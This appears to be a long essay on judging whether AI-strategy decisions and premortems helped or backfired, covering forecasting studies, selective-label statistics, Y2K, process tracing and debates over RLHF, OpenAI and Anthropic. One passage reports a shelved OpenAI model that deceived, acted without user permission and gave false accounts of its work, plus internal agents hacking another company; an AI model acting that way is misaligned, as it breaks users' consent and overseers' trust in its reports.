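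On nuclear proliferation, specialists had an average error score of 0.034, against 0.057 for the other forecasters (lower is better). When the specialists rated an event more likely than not, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the others, so they were not just raising more alarms. On borders, the specialists did no better than the others (0.097 against 0.092), and errors grew with the length of the forecast about two and a half times as fast as they did on proliferation.

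This is evidence of long-range foresight, but Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success. The 1988 group contained only four proliferation specialists. A single event could also have changed the ranking. In 1997 the specialists gave a 5 per cent chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, while the others gave 13 per cent. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73) if somebody had. The same forecasters also gave estimates for the next hundred years, and nobody can finish scoring those until 2097.

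Even a larger study might not have settled the argument over whether long-range forecasting is possible. Tetlock and colleagues note that sceptics can attribute any success to luck or an easy question, while believers can blame any failure on a small sample or poorly trained forecasters. They propose that both sides agree in advance which results would change their minds, and by how much. People who disagree about an AI grant could do the same, though they would still have to wait for the results.

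The closest equivalent for AI is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the 172 questions participants answered, or 22 per cent, had resolved by mid-2025. The next batch resolves in 2030.

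Accuracy on the tournament's early questions has so far not shown whose views about risks in 2100 deserve more trust, although the designers hoped it would. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were all close to zero. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, although the group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's. If the lack of correlation holds up, a funder cannot use forecasters' accuracy over three years to choose advisers on risks thirty years away.

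These studies also differ from a premortem in that the forecasters mostly predicted whether something would happen, whereas a premortem team has to predict what will happen if it makes a particular grant. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but they did significantly worse on "if" questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

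### Being right about AI and acting well

The pace of AI progress is one of the few subjects in AI strategy where feedback now comes quickly. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

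Todd himself expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He also gave a 7 per cent chance that AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by December 2027. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one of these in September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for such a result was about 2054.

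These misses may offer fewer lessons than they seem to. Some forecasting experts quoted in the Astral Codex Ten post think that because AI's abilities rise together, one large mistake by forecasters showed up in many questions. Still, Todd could identify two errors in his reasoning: he had not trusted the faster trend since 2024, and he had misread how benchmark scores grow. He had corrected both by the end of 2025, whereas no funder could find out that quickly whether a grant had backfired.

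Predicting AI progress correctly does not show that somebody acted well, either. In 2015 a journalist criticised effective altruists for worrying about AI. By 2026 he had left journalism and was working for Coefficient Giving, and he wrote that his criticism had been a mistake and that they had been right to take AI seriously. One reader agreed that they had foreseen where AI was heading, but doubted that their work had done much to reduce the danger. Another suggested that early safety efforts might have started the race between laboratories sooner and intensified it.

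If that is true, accurate foresight contributed to the harm, because a person who expects AI to become enormously powerful has an obvious reason to found a laboratory. Being right about the pace of AI makes an action's effects larger, whether those effects are good or bad. An evaluator who credited a premortem for predicting fast progress would be testing the team's forecasting, but the funder needs to know whether the premortem improved the grant.

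### A lawsuit too young to judge

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development for the sake of safety. Leaders at OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind said publicly the same day that they agreed. Less than a week later, four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued, Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The subscribers allege that the leaders made an illegal agreement that lowers the value of their subscriptions, but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own.

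Amodei had anticipated the legal problem, and his essay asked the US government for a narrow waiver from competition law for certain safety conversations. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the companies did not need to wait for one. If the companies had held a premortem, they would probably have listed a lawsuit as a risk, and an evaluator could have confirmed within a week that it had happened.

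But a lawsuit alone does not show that the leaders' statements backfired. The statements may have made a slowdown harder if the companies' lawyers now forbid all contact between rival safety teams, or easier if the court dismisses the case and explains what companies may discuss. If the companies do slow down, the benefit may outweigh the harm from the lawsuit. These outcomes could take years to become clear, and longer if there are appeals.

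### Whether faster AI shortens the wait

Because AI now moves so quickly, the effects of a decision may appear sooner. Todd's forecasts partly support this, since by 2026 he could see that a forecast for 2030 had been too slow. But lessons about AI strategy also go out of date sooner. A premortem checklist that worked well on grants for testing chatbots may miss the main risks of grants for monitoring teams of AI agents.

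Suppose evidence loses half its value every h years as the technology changes. Results that arrive after D years are then worth 2^(−D/h) of what fresh results are worth. With a five-year delay and a five-year half-life, they are worth half. If AI develops twice as fast and both the delay and the half-life fall to 2.5 years, they are still worth half. The funder now gets results every 2.5 years, but if the period in which its decisions matter also shrinks from ten years to five, it still gets only two rounds of results.

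Only part of the delay is likely to shrink. Suppose the original five years consisted of three until the effects occurred, one until outsiders could see them and one until opinion settled. Faster AI might halve the first part, but courts, journalists and former employees bound by agreements would take as long as before. The delay would fall only to 3.5 years, while the half-life fell to 2.5. Results would be worth 2^(−1.4), or about 38 per cent, as much as fresh ones, and only one full round would fit into five years.

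These numbers are invented. A funder could do better by shortening the parts of the delay that it controls. It could make early access to information a condition of the testing grant, for example through a report every six months on how laboratories had cited the organisation's results. It could also use early indicators instead of final outcomes, if those indicators track the harm it cares about.

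## Outcomes nobody can observe

Faster reporting helps only with results that exist, and a grant that the foundation drops after its premortem will never have any.

### Two missing counterfactuals

To credit the premortem with preventing a backfire, an evaluator needs to know both what the grant would have done and what the staff would have done without the premortem.

A method's effect is the difference between the result of the decision people made with it and the result of the decision they would have made without it. If the two decisions are the same, the method changed nothing, however shrewd its warnings were. Suppose the premortem correctly persuades the staff that the grant would do harm. It still prevented nothing if the board was going to reject the grant a week later because of its cost. The staff may also be certain that the premortem changed their minds but not know whether the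 change was for the better. That can happen even when the foundation goes ahead with an amended grant, because there are no results from the original version to compare it with.

### When people heed the warning

If a premortem team predicts that a plan will cause harm and convinces the foundation to drop it, the team never learns whether the prediction was right. A weather forecaster who predicts rain can check by evening, because the forecast does not affect the rain.

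Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, where a label is the recorded outcome of a case. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of bail. A judge can learn whether a defendant would return to court only by releasing them, because a jailed defendant has no chance to abscond. Judges choose whom to release, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) reports that judges make millions of these decisions a year. Researchers therefore have far more cases than any AI funder will have, but they still cannot measure how well judges decide directly from these outcomes.

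Medicine has a similar problem called verification bias, which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to work from 1983. It arises when only some patients get the definitive test for a disease. In screening, those are often the patients who screened positive, so doctors learn about false alarms but not about missed cases. Evaluators of a backfire-prevention method face the reverse problem, because they eventually learn about the backfires it missed but never about its false alarms.

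In an example with invented numbers, a funder considers 100 plans, 20 of which would backfire. Its method flags 30 of the 100, including 12 that would backfire. The funder drops all 30 and carries out the other 70.

| | Would backfire | Would not backfire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and dropped | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Carried out | 8 | 62 | 70 |

This method is quite good. A plan that it flags has a 40 per cent chance of backfiring, against 11.4 per cent for a plan that it passes. But observers see only 8 backfires in 70 plans, along with 30 rejected proposals. They would see the same if the true backfire rate had been 11.4 per cent and the method had rejected 30 plans at random. The record is consistent with any number of true alarms from 0 to 30.

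Statisticians call this partial identification, because the data narrow the answer only to a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports only ranges for cases where the decision-maker, such as a judge, knows things that are not in the data. It reaches exact figures by assuming, roughly, that similar cases would turn out alike whether or not the decision-maker selected them, and that every kind of case had some chance of being selected.

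Whether the funder should keep its method depends on the row it cannot see. If a backfire does as much harm as a good plan does good, the method leaves the world worse off, because it avoids 12 units of harm but gives up 18 units of good. It breaks even if the average backfire does 1.5 times as much harm as a good plan does good. The useless method would prevent only about 3.4 backfires and lose 26.6 good plans, so the average backfire would have to do nearly eight times as much harm as a good plan does good to justify using it.

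These figures assume that the funder would otherwise have carried out all 100 plans. Perhaps its staff would have turned down 6 of the 12 bad plans anyway, since some were obviously bad, along with 3 of the 18 good ones. In that case, the method itself prevented 6 backfires and blocked 15 good plans, and the break-even ratio rises to 2.5.

The 18 good plans are also invisible in that only a few disappointed applicants will ever complain about them. A funder that judged itself by its visible backfires would be tempted to make its method stricter every year, and it could avoid nearly all of them by funding almost nothing.

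### A model that OpenAI did not release

Even a warning based on good evidence leaves some things unknown, as a recent case shows. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was cancelling the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had done badly in alignment tests. It was more deceptive than its predecessor, pushed ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done.

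OpenAI was testing a model, which gave it better evidence than a premortem provides about a strategy. Its researchers could give the model many tasks and see how often it misbehaved, but the foundation cannot test its grant repeatedly before making it.

Even so, the tests measured the model's behaviour, not what would have happened if OpenAI had released it. The deception might have led to a serious accident, or only to complaints and a quick correction. Outsiders also can't tell what OpenAI would have done without these particular tests. It was already investigating several security incidents, including one in which hundreds of its internal agents hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, so it might have held the model back anyway.

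The benefits lost by shelving a release are just as hard to observe. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the Journal's report, the model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and keeping it from being lazy, and this model had become less lazy. Nobody can count the work that people would have done with it. Shelving a release also doesn't remove all the danger, since many of the publicly known incidents involved internal OpenAI models that the company never meant to release.

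### The year-2000 bug

To save storage, early programmers wrote years with two digits, so in 2000 many computers might have read the date as 1900. Companies and governments spent perhaps $300 billion to $500 billion finding and correcting the fault, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. People have argued for a quarter of a century over whether the repairs worked or the danger was small to begin with.

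The economist John Quiggin was sceptical before 1 January 2000 and remained so afterwards. Quiggin (2005), in *The Y2K scare*, argues that organisations wasted most of the money they spent on Y2K repairs. His best evidence comes from places that made few repairs. Italy's official year-2000 body did not meet until February 1999, and Italians repaired only critical systems. Many schools and small businesses elsewhere also did little, and few of them had trouble. Quiggin thinks most organisations should have waited and fixed whatever broke. He says few managers recommended this because they would have been blamed for any failure, whereas those who recommended repairs could take credit if nothing went wrong.

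*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defends the spending on Y2K. The committee admitted that the lack of trouble abroad had surprised it, but offered several explanations. Countries that started late used tools and lessons from those that had started early, and they may have made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised. Multinational companies had also fixed their own sites around the world.

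If that is right, Italy got part of the benefit of American spending, so comparing the two countries makes that spending look less useful than it was. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte's international work on the problem, gives some support for this in *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (2017). He reports that the estimated cost of repairs was one to two dollars per line of code in 1996, and that automated tools eventually cut it to a few pennies. He also cites estimates that Italy spent about $97 per telephone line in 1999, against $195 in the United States. Telephone lines are a crude measure of how many computers a country has, but these figures suggest that Italy did about half as much as America, rather than nothing.

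Quiggin replies that if late starters could use others' work so cheaply, Australia should have started late too. This is a fair point about Australia but not about the whole world, because somebody had to develop the tools first.

Unlike AI funders, engineers could also observe the counterfactual, at least for one machine at a time, by setting the clock forward. In 1998 a Swedish nuclear utility did this with a reactor's computers, which failed to recognise the date and shut the reactor down. When Chrysler tried it at an assembly plant, the security system would not let anyone in or out. So some of the faults were real, and the repairs removed them, but other fears were greatly exaggerated. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem reported that forecasters had expected 2 to 3 per cent of the chips built into equipment to fail, until tests in late 1999 put the figure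 at 0.001 per cent.

No test on a single machine could show what would have happened to the world if most organisations had waited for things to break. Waiting works badly when a failure is hard to notice. Thomas describes a pathology system in nine British hospitals that began to miscalculate women's ages in January 2000. More than 150 pregnant women received wrong test results, and some at high risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome were told they needed no further tests. Nobody discovered the error until a health visitor noticed an unusual number of affected births.

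The evidence seems to favour repairing the critical systems and to count against much of the other checking, but it does not show how much checking was justified, and hardly anyone tried to find out. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, and its government's 17-page report on the programme contained no cost-benefit analysis. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that almost nobody had changed their mind.

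### Plans that somebody else carries out

Italy was useful to the sceptics because it had done less than other countries. An evaluator of premortems could look for the reverse, a plan that one funder dropped after a warning and another carried out.

Researchers on bail use a systematic version of this idea. Some judges release far more people than others. If a court assigns cases roughly at random, a lenient judge's releases will include many defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses these differences to compare judges with an algorithm. It starts with the defendants a lenient judge released and treats those the algorithm rates riskiest as jailed, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. It then checks whether a smaller share of the remaining defendants absconded than of those the stricter judge released.

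The same reasoning could fill in much of the missing row in the table above. A second funder might receive 100 plans from the same pool, carry out 95 and see 18 backfire. Its 100 plans would then include between 18 and 23 bad ones, depending on how many of the five it rejected were bad. Leaving chance aside, the cautious funder's 100 plans should include a number in the same range. It has seen 8 backfire, so between 10 and 15 of its 30 alarms were true, a much narrower range than 0 to 30.

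This works only if both funders receive the same kinds of plans. In AI strategy, applicants choose whom to approach, and a funder that accepts a plan another has rejected usually has a reason. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that unrecorded factors can affect both a decision and its outcome, and that ignoring them makes an evaluation misleading. For example, the second funder might know that the new organisation's director is unusually careful. If the project goes well, the first funder's warning will look like a false alarm, though it would have been right under most directors. The applicants may also hear why the first funder refused and correct the fault before approaching the second.

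Some plans find no funder, so nobody can observe their outcomes. The usual statistical corrections require every kind of case to have some chance of showing its outcome. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because the cases that look clearest to the experts never appear in the data. Some of these missing outcomes don't matter for evaluating a premortem. If every funder would reject a plan without holding a premortem, the premortem deserves no credit for stopping it. The missing outcomes that do matter are those of plans that people reject only because of the premortem, and an evaluator will be unable to observe more of them as more funders adopt the method.

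### Overruled warnings and near misses

Sometimes decision-makers go ahead despite a warning. If the funder in the example overruled 10 of its 30 alarms at random, about 4 of those 10 plans would backfire, compared with about 1 in 10 of the plans that raised no alarm. That would be some evidence that the alarms help predict backfire.

But leaders presumably overrule the warnings they find least convincing, rather than a random sample. If only 1 of the 10 plans backfired, the method would look no better than chance, even if 11 of the 20 alarms that the funder heeded were true. The method could also look better than it is, if leaders mostly overrule warnings about big, risky projects that they badly want to do. A funder could remove either bias by drawing lots to decide which borderline plans go ahead.

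Even with a lottery, people who have heard a warning would still behave differently. The foundation might go ahead with its testing grant but read every laboratory announcement with suspicion. If that vigilance prevents the harm, an evaluator will record the warning as a false alarm. Overruled warnings are a fair test only if people ignore them completely after deciding to proceed.

Calling an event a near miss requires a different assumption, that it would have caused real harm if one thing had gone differently. Thomas repeats an unusually clear example from the end of 1996, a leap year. The control software at an aluminium plant subtracted the days it had counted from 366, got zero where it needed a positive number and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its staff heard the news in time and switched to manual control, which saved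 millions of dollars. Otherwise the Tasmanian plant would almost certainly have suffered similar damage, because the same software had just shut down the first plant.

In AI strategy, more steps separate a near miss from a disaster. The misleading announcement that a laboratory dropped in the earlier example would have led to disaster only if regulators had believed it, the model had been dangerous, and nobody else had caught the problem. If each of these steps had a 50% chance of happening given the ones before it, the near miss should count as one eighth of a disaster. Somebody also has to notice and report near misses, so a careful organisation may appear to have more of them than a careless one.

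### Tracing a single case

When there is nothing to compare a case with, an evaluator can still look inside it. Political scientists use process tracing, which means working out what traces each explanation of an event should have left and then looking for them. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the evidence into four tests:

- A straw-in-the-wind test shifts the balance slightly either way.
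- A hoop test is one that an explanation must pass to survive, though passing does not prove it.
- A smoking-gun test confirms an explanation if passed, but failing it does only modest damage.
- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

Collier cautions against treating these categories as rigid, and a 2019 addendum recommends later work that uses Bayesian tools to treat them as matters of degree. This approach is easy to apply to the foundation's grant. The explanation under test is that the premortem led the staff to add the condition on how the organisation words its results. The evaluator starts undecided, giving this explanation a 50 per cent chance of being true, and the chances in the middle columns are invented.

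| Test and trace | Chance of the trace if the premortem led to the condition | Chance if it did not | Confidence if the trace is there | Confidence if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind: staff remember the premortem as useful | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Hoop: no draft from before the premortem contains the condition | 98% | 50% | 66% | 4% |
| Smoking gun: an email that afternoon gives the premortem as the reason | 40% | 2% | 95% | 38% |
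| Doubly decisive: a complete log of changes gives the premortem as the reason | 98% | 2% | 98% | 2% |

Evidence as strong as that in the bottom row is rare in practice, according to the evaluation guide BetterEvaluation. Several weaker traces can add up to the same confidence, but only if they are independent. An email and an interview with its author are nearly one piece of evidence. And if staff know that an evaluator will look for such emails, they may write them whether or not they are true, so the emails would count only as straw-in-the-wind evidence, not as a smoking gun.

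Even a genuine email shows only that the premortem prompted the condition. A lawyer reviewing the contract might have added the same words a month later. Collier's addendum makes the related point that rival explanations do not always exclude one another. To find out what the staff would have done without the premortem, the evaluator would have to check which reviews were still to come and whether they had caught similar problems in other grants.

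Drafts, minutes and emails are good evidence of what the staff would have done, but much poorer evidence of what effects the grant would have had, particularly if the foundation dropped it. In that case, the best available evidence may be outside the foundation, for instance in a laboratory's plans for publicising test results. The staff were probably right to worry if the laboratory had already written a press release with a blank space for the tester's name. If its lawyers had forbidden any mention of outside tests, the premortem probably led the foundation to drop a good grant.

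## Disagreement in hindsight over whether an action helped or harmed

Even if the foundation obtained the laboratory's publicity plans, the regulators' emails and a full record of how each model reached the public, its staff could still disagree about whether the testing grant did harm. This has happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Safety researchers published their work on it from 2017 onwards, and well-informed people who have read the same papers still disagree about whether that work did more good than harm.

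### The dispute over RLHF

Paul Christiano joined OpenAI in 2017 and worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems using people's judgments of their behaviour. By 2019 OpenAI's safety researchers had applied RLHF to language models, and colleagues later used it to build InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI also used RLHF to train ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off a rush of investment. If ChatGPT needed RLHF to succeed, people who wanted to make AI safer helped speed up AI development.

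Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) defends the work, arguing that researchers cannot get far with harder alignment problems until they have dealt with the basic ones. For example, it is hard to study how a model learns to mislead its human raters before anyone has trained a model on human ratings. More ambitious proposals, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, also build on RLHF.

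He thinks the harm was small. In a footnote added much later, he makes a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He puts the speed-up at a few tenths of a per cent from 2017 to 2020, and 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days.

Christiano also thinks that others would have developed RLHF anyway once it mattered commercially, and that cruder techniques would have worked nearly as well until then. In his view, which is a version of the overhang argument, holding it back would have made later progress faster. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and then money and effort would have arrived more suddenly, leaving less time to react. He expects such effects to cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

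Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. He also doubted that others would have done the work. He knew of only one other laboratory with its own RLHF system, Anthropic, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

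Christiano called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, so Habryka set out his arithmetic. He guessed that companies invested $200 billion to $500 billion a year in AI, including what Google and Microsoft spent internally. He thought this might vary by about half from year to year, and that half of the variation depended on which products took off. That put the variation due to products at $50 billion to $125 billion, of which $10 billion is 8 to 20 per cent.

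Once Christiano realised how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised it by 2 to 5 per cent. They still disagreed about timing. Christiano estimated that without the ChatGPT release, powerful AI would have arrived 1 to 4 weeks later, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Habryka thought the extra money would go more directly into building general AI than most investment does, and he thought it possible that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

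Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, has since made a broader criticism in *What just happened?* (2026). The whole community of alignment researchers meant to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but Ngo argues that they instead played a major part in advancing capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. He calls this "pessimization", his term for producing the opposite of one's stated goals.

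Ngo also rejects Christiano's claim that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if it had been trained with supervised learning, in which a model learns to imitate examples of good conversation. He cites OpenAI's report that its human raters preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

### Four questions in one

To decide whether RLHF backfired, an evaluator has to answer four questions: what happened, what would have happened otherwise, which effects count as good, and over what period to count them. More data would help a lot with the first question, somewhat with the second, and much less with the other two.

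People disagree about how much RLHF improved ChatGPT. In the InstructGPT result, raters preferred the outputs of a small model trained with RLHF to those of a larger one. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Christiano's claim is about how RLHF compares with supervised learning. Ngo adds in brackets that the larger model had been through supervised training, but the OpenAI sentence he quotes mentions only GPT-3. If it was the ordinary GPT-3, the result shows only that training a model to follow instructions works better than not doing so. Ngo also cites the researcher Beth Barnes's caution that the small model had probably learned to please those particular raters.

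Two later versions of GPT-3 allow a closer comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, though it may also have changed other things between the two. Christiano thought text-davinci-003 was a real but modest improvement. He gave more weight to ChatGPT's design as a conversational assistant and to how easily the public could use it. One commenter had tested the older model in conversation and found ChatGPT clearly better.

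In February 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that became hostile to some of its users. Habryka took this as a sign that without RLHF, companies get a product too unruly to sell. But he was relying on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that even text-davinci-002 did not.

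A laboratory could settle much of this by training one copy of a model with RLHF and another with supervised learning, spending the same amount on each, and letting thousands of people use both. The experiment would show how much worse the supervised chatbot was, though not how investors in 2022 would have reacted to it.

Christiano's best answer to Habryka is that ChatGPT caused a shock because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thinks the release of GPT-4 would probably have had the same effect. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so on this view ChatGPT brought the boom forward by only about 15 weeks, and powerful AI by less, because progress does not depend on investment alone. However, OpenAI also trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so the argument is a better defence of releasing ChatGPT than of developing RLHF.

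Christiano thinks that without him, John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, would still have developed RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would help companies sell AI.

Ngo extends this point to other companies. Geoffrey Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where he led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic did similar work. Researchers at each company could say that somebody else would do this work anyway, but the people most likely to do it were also, at least nominally, working on alignment.

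Christiano and Ngo could both be right, because they are asking about different sets of people. If Christiano alone had stayed away, his colleagues might have done the same work a few months later, but if all the safety researchers had stayed away, it could have taken much longer. An evaluator therefore has to say whose decision they are judging.

The effects of separate people need not add up to 100 per cent of the total impact. A commenter on Christiano's post gives the example of two founders, neither of whom would have started their company without the other. Each founder's effect is therefore the company's whole impact, and their two effects add up to twice that.

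Emails and interviews could show which companies were planning to train models on human ratings, and when. For example, Ngo quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, as saying he had expected Sparrow's method to fail because it "seemed too easy", which suggests that at least one rival did not consider RLHF an obvious next step. More such evidence would narrow the range of plausible counterfactuals, but nobody can rerun those years without the early RLHF papers.

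Even if everyone agreed that RLHF had brought powerful AI forward by two weeks, they could still disagree about whether that was bad. Christiano thinks it might even be good for a shock like ChatGPT to come a week sooner. He also thinks a week's delay in 2018 would have gained little, because so few people were working to reduce the danger. Wei Dai argues that companies solve the problems they understand and neglect the obscure ones. If he is right, lost time matters more, because the obscure problems need it most.

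Suppose early RLHF research did as much good as a three-week delay in powerful AI would have done. It helped overall if it also brought powerful AI forward by four days, but did net harm if it brought it forward by six weeks. But someone who thinks the early warning was worth more than the lost time would say it helped in both cases.

Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising advanced AI, asked Ngo to weigh the benefits more carefully. Marks thinks today's models could cause a lot of havoc but mostly don't. They also produce text that roughly describes their reasoning, which people can monitor. He believes past alignment work deserves some of the credit.

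Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected but thought this was mostly luck. He also said that weighing the benefits would mean judging counterfactuals that he doesn't think anyone can reliably evaluate. For the same reason, he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world, though he is confident that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals are unfit to hold great power. He may therefore not firmly disagree with Christiano about whether RLHF has done more good than harm, though he severely criticizes how Christiano defends it.

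The verdict also depends on which goal and baseline the evaluator uses. One commenter found it plausible that safety researchers had failed to advance alignment faster than capabilities, but thought it very unclear whether they had failed at their goals overall. Another objected to Ngo's word "pessimization" because it suggests that safety researchers did worse than if they had done nothing, when they may merely have done worse than if they had worked only on safety. By that looser standard, effective altruists would have harmed farm animals when some of them chose to work on AI instead.

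More data can help when a value judgment depends on facts, such as whether the alarm over ChatGPT led to useful laws. But even with more data, evaluators must still decide for themselves how to weigh a benefit to people alive now against a small increase in the risk of extinction.

The verdict also depends on when the evaluator stops counting effects. An evaluation that stopped at the end of 2023 would have included the rush of investment but none of the slower progress that the overhang argument predicts for later. Ngo thinks this slowdown is unlikely to come. He complains that people defended speeding up whichever part of AI development they were working on and assumed that something else would limit progress later. The strongest remaining candidate for this was the difficulty of increasing the supply of computing hardware, but Ngo thinks huge spending is now weakening that limit too. AI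 investment made up 39 per cent of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025.

Ngo adds that some of the same people now take seriously the idea that AI could improve itself very quickly using existing chips. If it could, the earlier work only brought that rapid self-improvement closer. Marks also found the overhang arguments bad or half-baked in retrospect. *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, calls the hardware version "a pretty bad argument".

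Christiano could fairly reply that he expected the overhang to cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of a delay, and that the effect may take longer to appear. But without a date by which progress should have slowed, no evidence could count against his prediction.

Judging the benefits also depends on timing. Christiano saw RLHF as a step towards methods such as debate, and he admits that he expected these methods to work on models about 100 times smaller than they did. He considers this error the best argument that the work had little impact, since researchers could have waited. Ngo says the next step never really came. Marks, who is still working on it, replies that researchers had to try RLHF first to tell whether debate was adding anything. If his team succeeds in 2030, a judgment made in 2026 will have counted most of RLHF's harms but not its main intended benefit. More data will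 come with time, but people will still have to agree on when to judge.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

The same questions apply to two larger decisions, the founding of OpenAI in 2015 and of Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI's founders worried that Google would control powerful AI. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that would put safety first.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | It built GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and rivals followed | It did not release its model Claude before ChatGPT, but later competed to build the most capable models |
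| What would have happened otherwise | Google might have built similar models months later, or years later | Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI or worked only on safety |
| Which effects count as good | Earlier public attention and less power for Google, against a faster race | More safety research and influence over policy, against one more competitor |
| When to stop counting | Perhaps after the boom that ChatGPT began | Perhaps after a crisis in which the company could use its influence |

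In OpenAI's case, people disagree most about what would have happened without it. Ngo quotes the journalist Karen Hao, who argues in *Empire of AI* that the expensive race to build ever larger models could have started only at OpenAI, because of its billionaire backers, its ideology and Sam Altman's talent for raising money. Ngo thinks she underrates the steady fall in the cost of computing, which would have made large models affordable to others in time. Both could agree that OpenAI made large models arrive sooner but still differ by years over how much sooner.

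For Anthropic, the last question matters more. Anthropic's defenders believe some company would have been at the frontier anyway, and that it is better to have one that worries about AI taking over. They think it has done more alignment research than another company would have in its place, and that it may support a pause when one is needed. Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 is some evidence that it may support a pause.

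Critics reply that Amodei helped create the race when he led the work to scale up GPT-3 at OpenAI, and that Anthropic draws safety researchers into making models more capable. As a commenter on Ngo's post points out, the case for founding Anthropic now depends largely on good things it has yet to do. An evaluator would have to either count promises as benefits or wait to see whether the company keeps them.

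The critics also need a realistic alternative, and *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, a reply to Ngo, doubts that there was one. Even if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had agreed to hold back, others were close behind. By July 2024, an open model from Meta was one point behind one of Anthropic's best on an index of AI capabilities. A year later, xAI's Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3. But the leading laboratories' decisions had also influenced those rivals, so the rivals' progress by 2025 does not show where they would have been without Anthropic.

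### How knowing the outcome changes judgment

Everyone in these disputes knows what happened after ChatGPT, and this can distort their judgment of earlier decisions. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. People who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34 per cent chance on average, while people he had told that the British won gave it 57 per cent. When he told other groups that a different outcome had occurred, they rated that outcome as more likely too.

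Hindsight bias is the tendency to rate an outcome as more likely after being told that it happened. Fischhoff found it even when he asked people to answer as they would have done without knowing the result. Jieying Chen, Gilad Feldman and colleagues repeated that experiment with about 900 people in 2021 and found a moderate effect.

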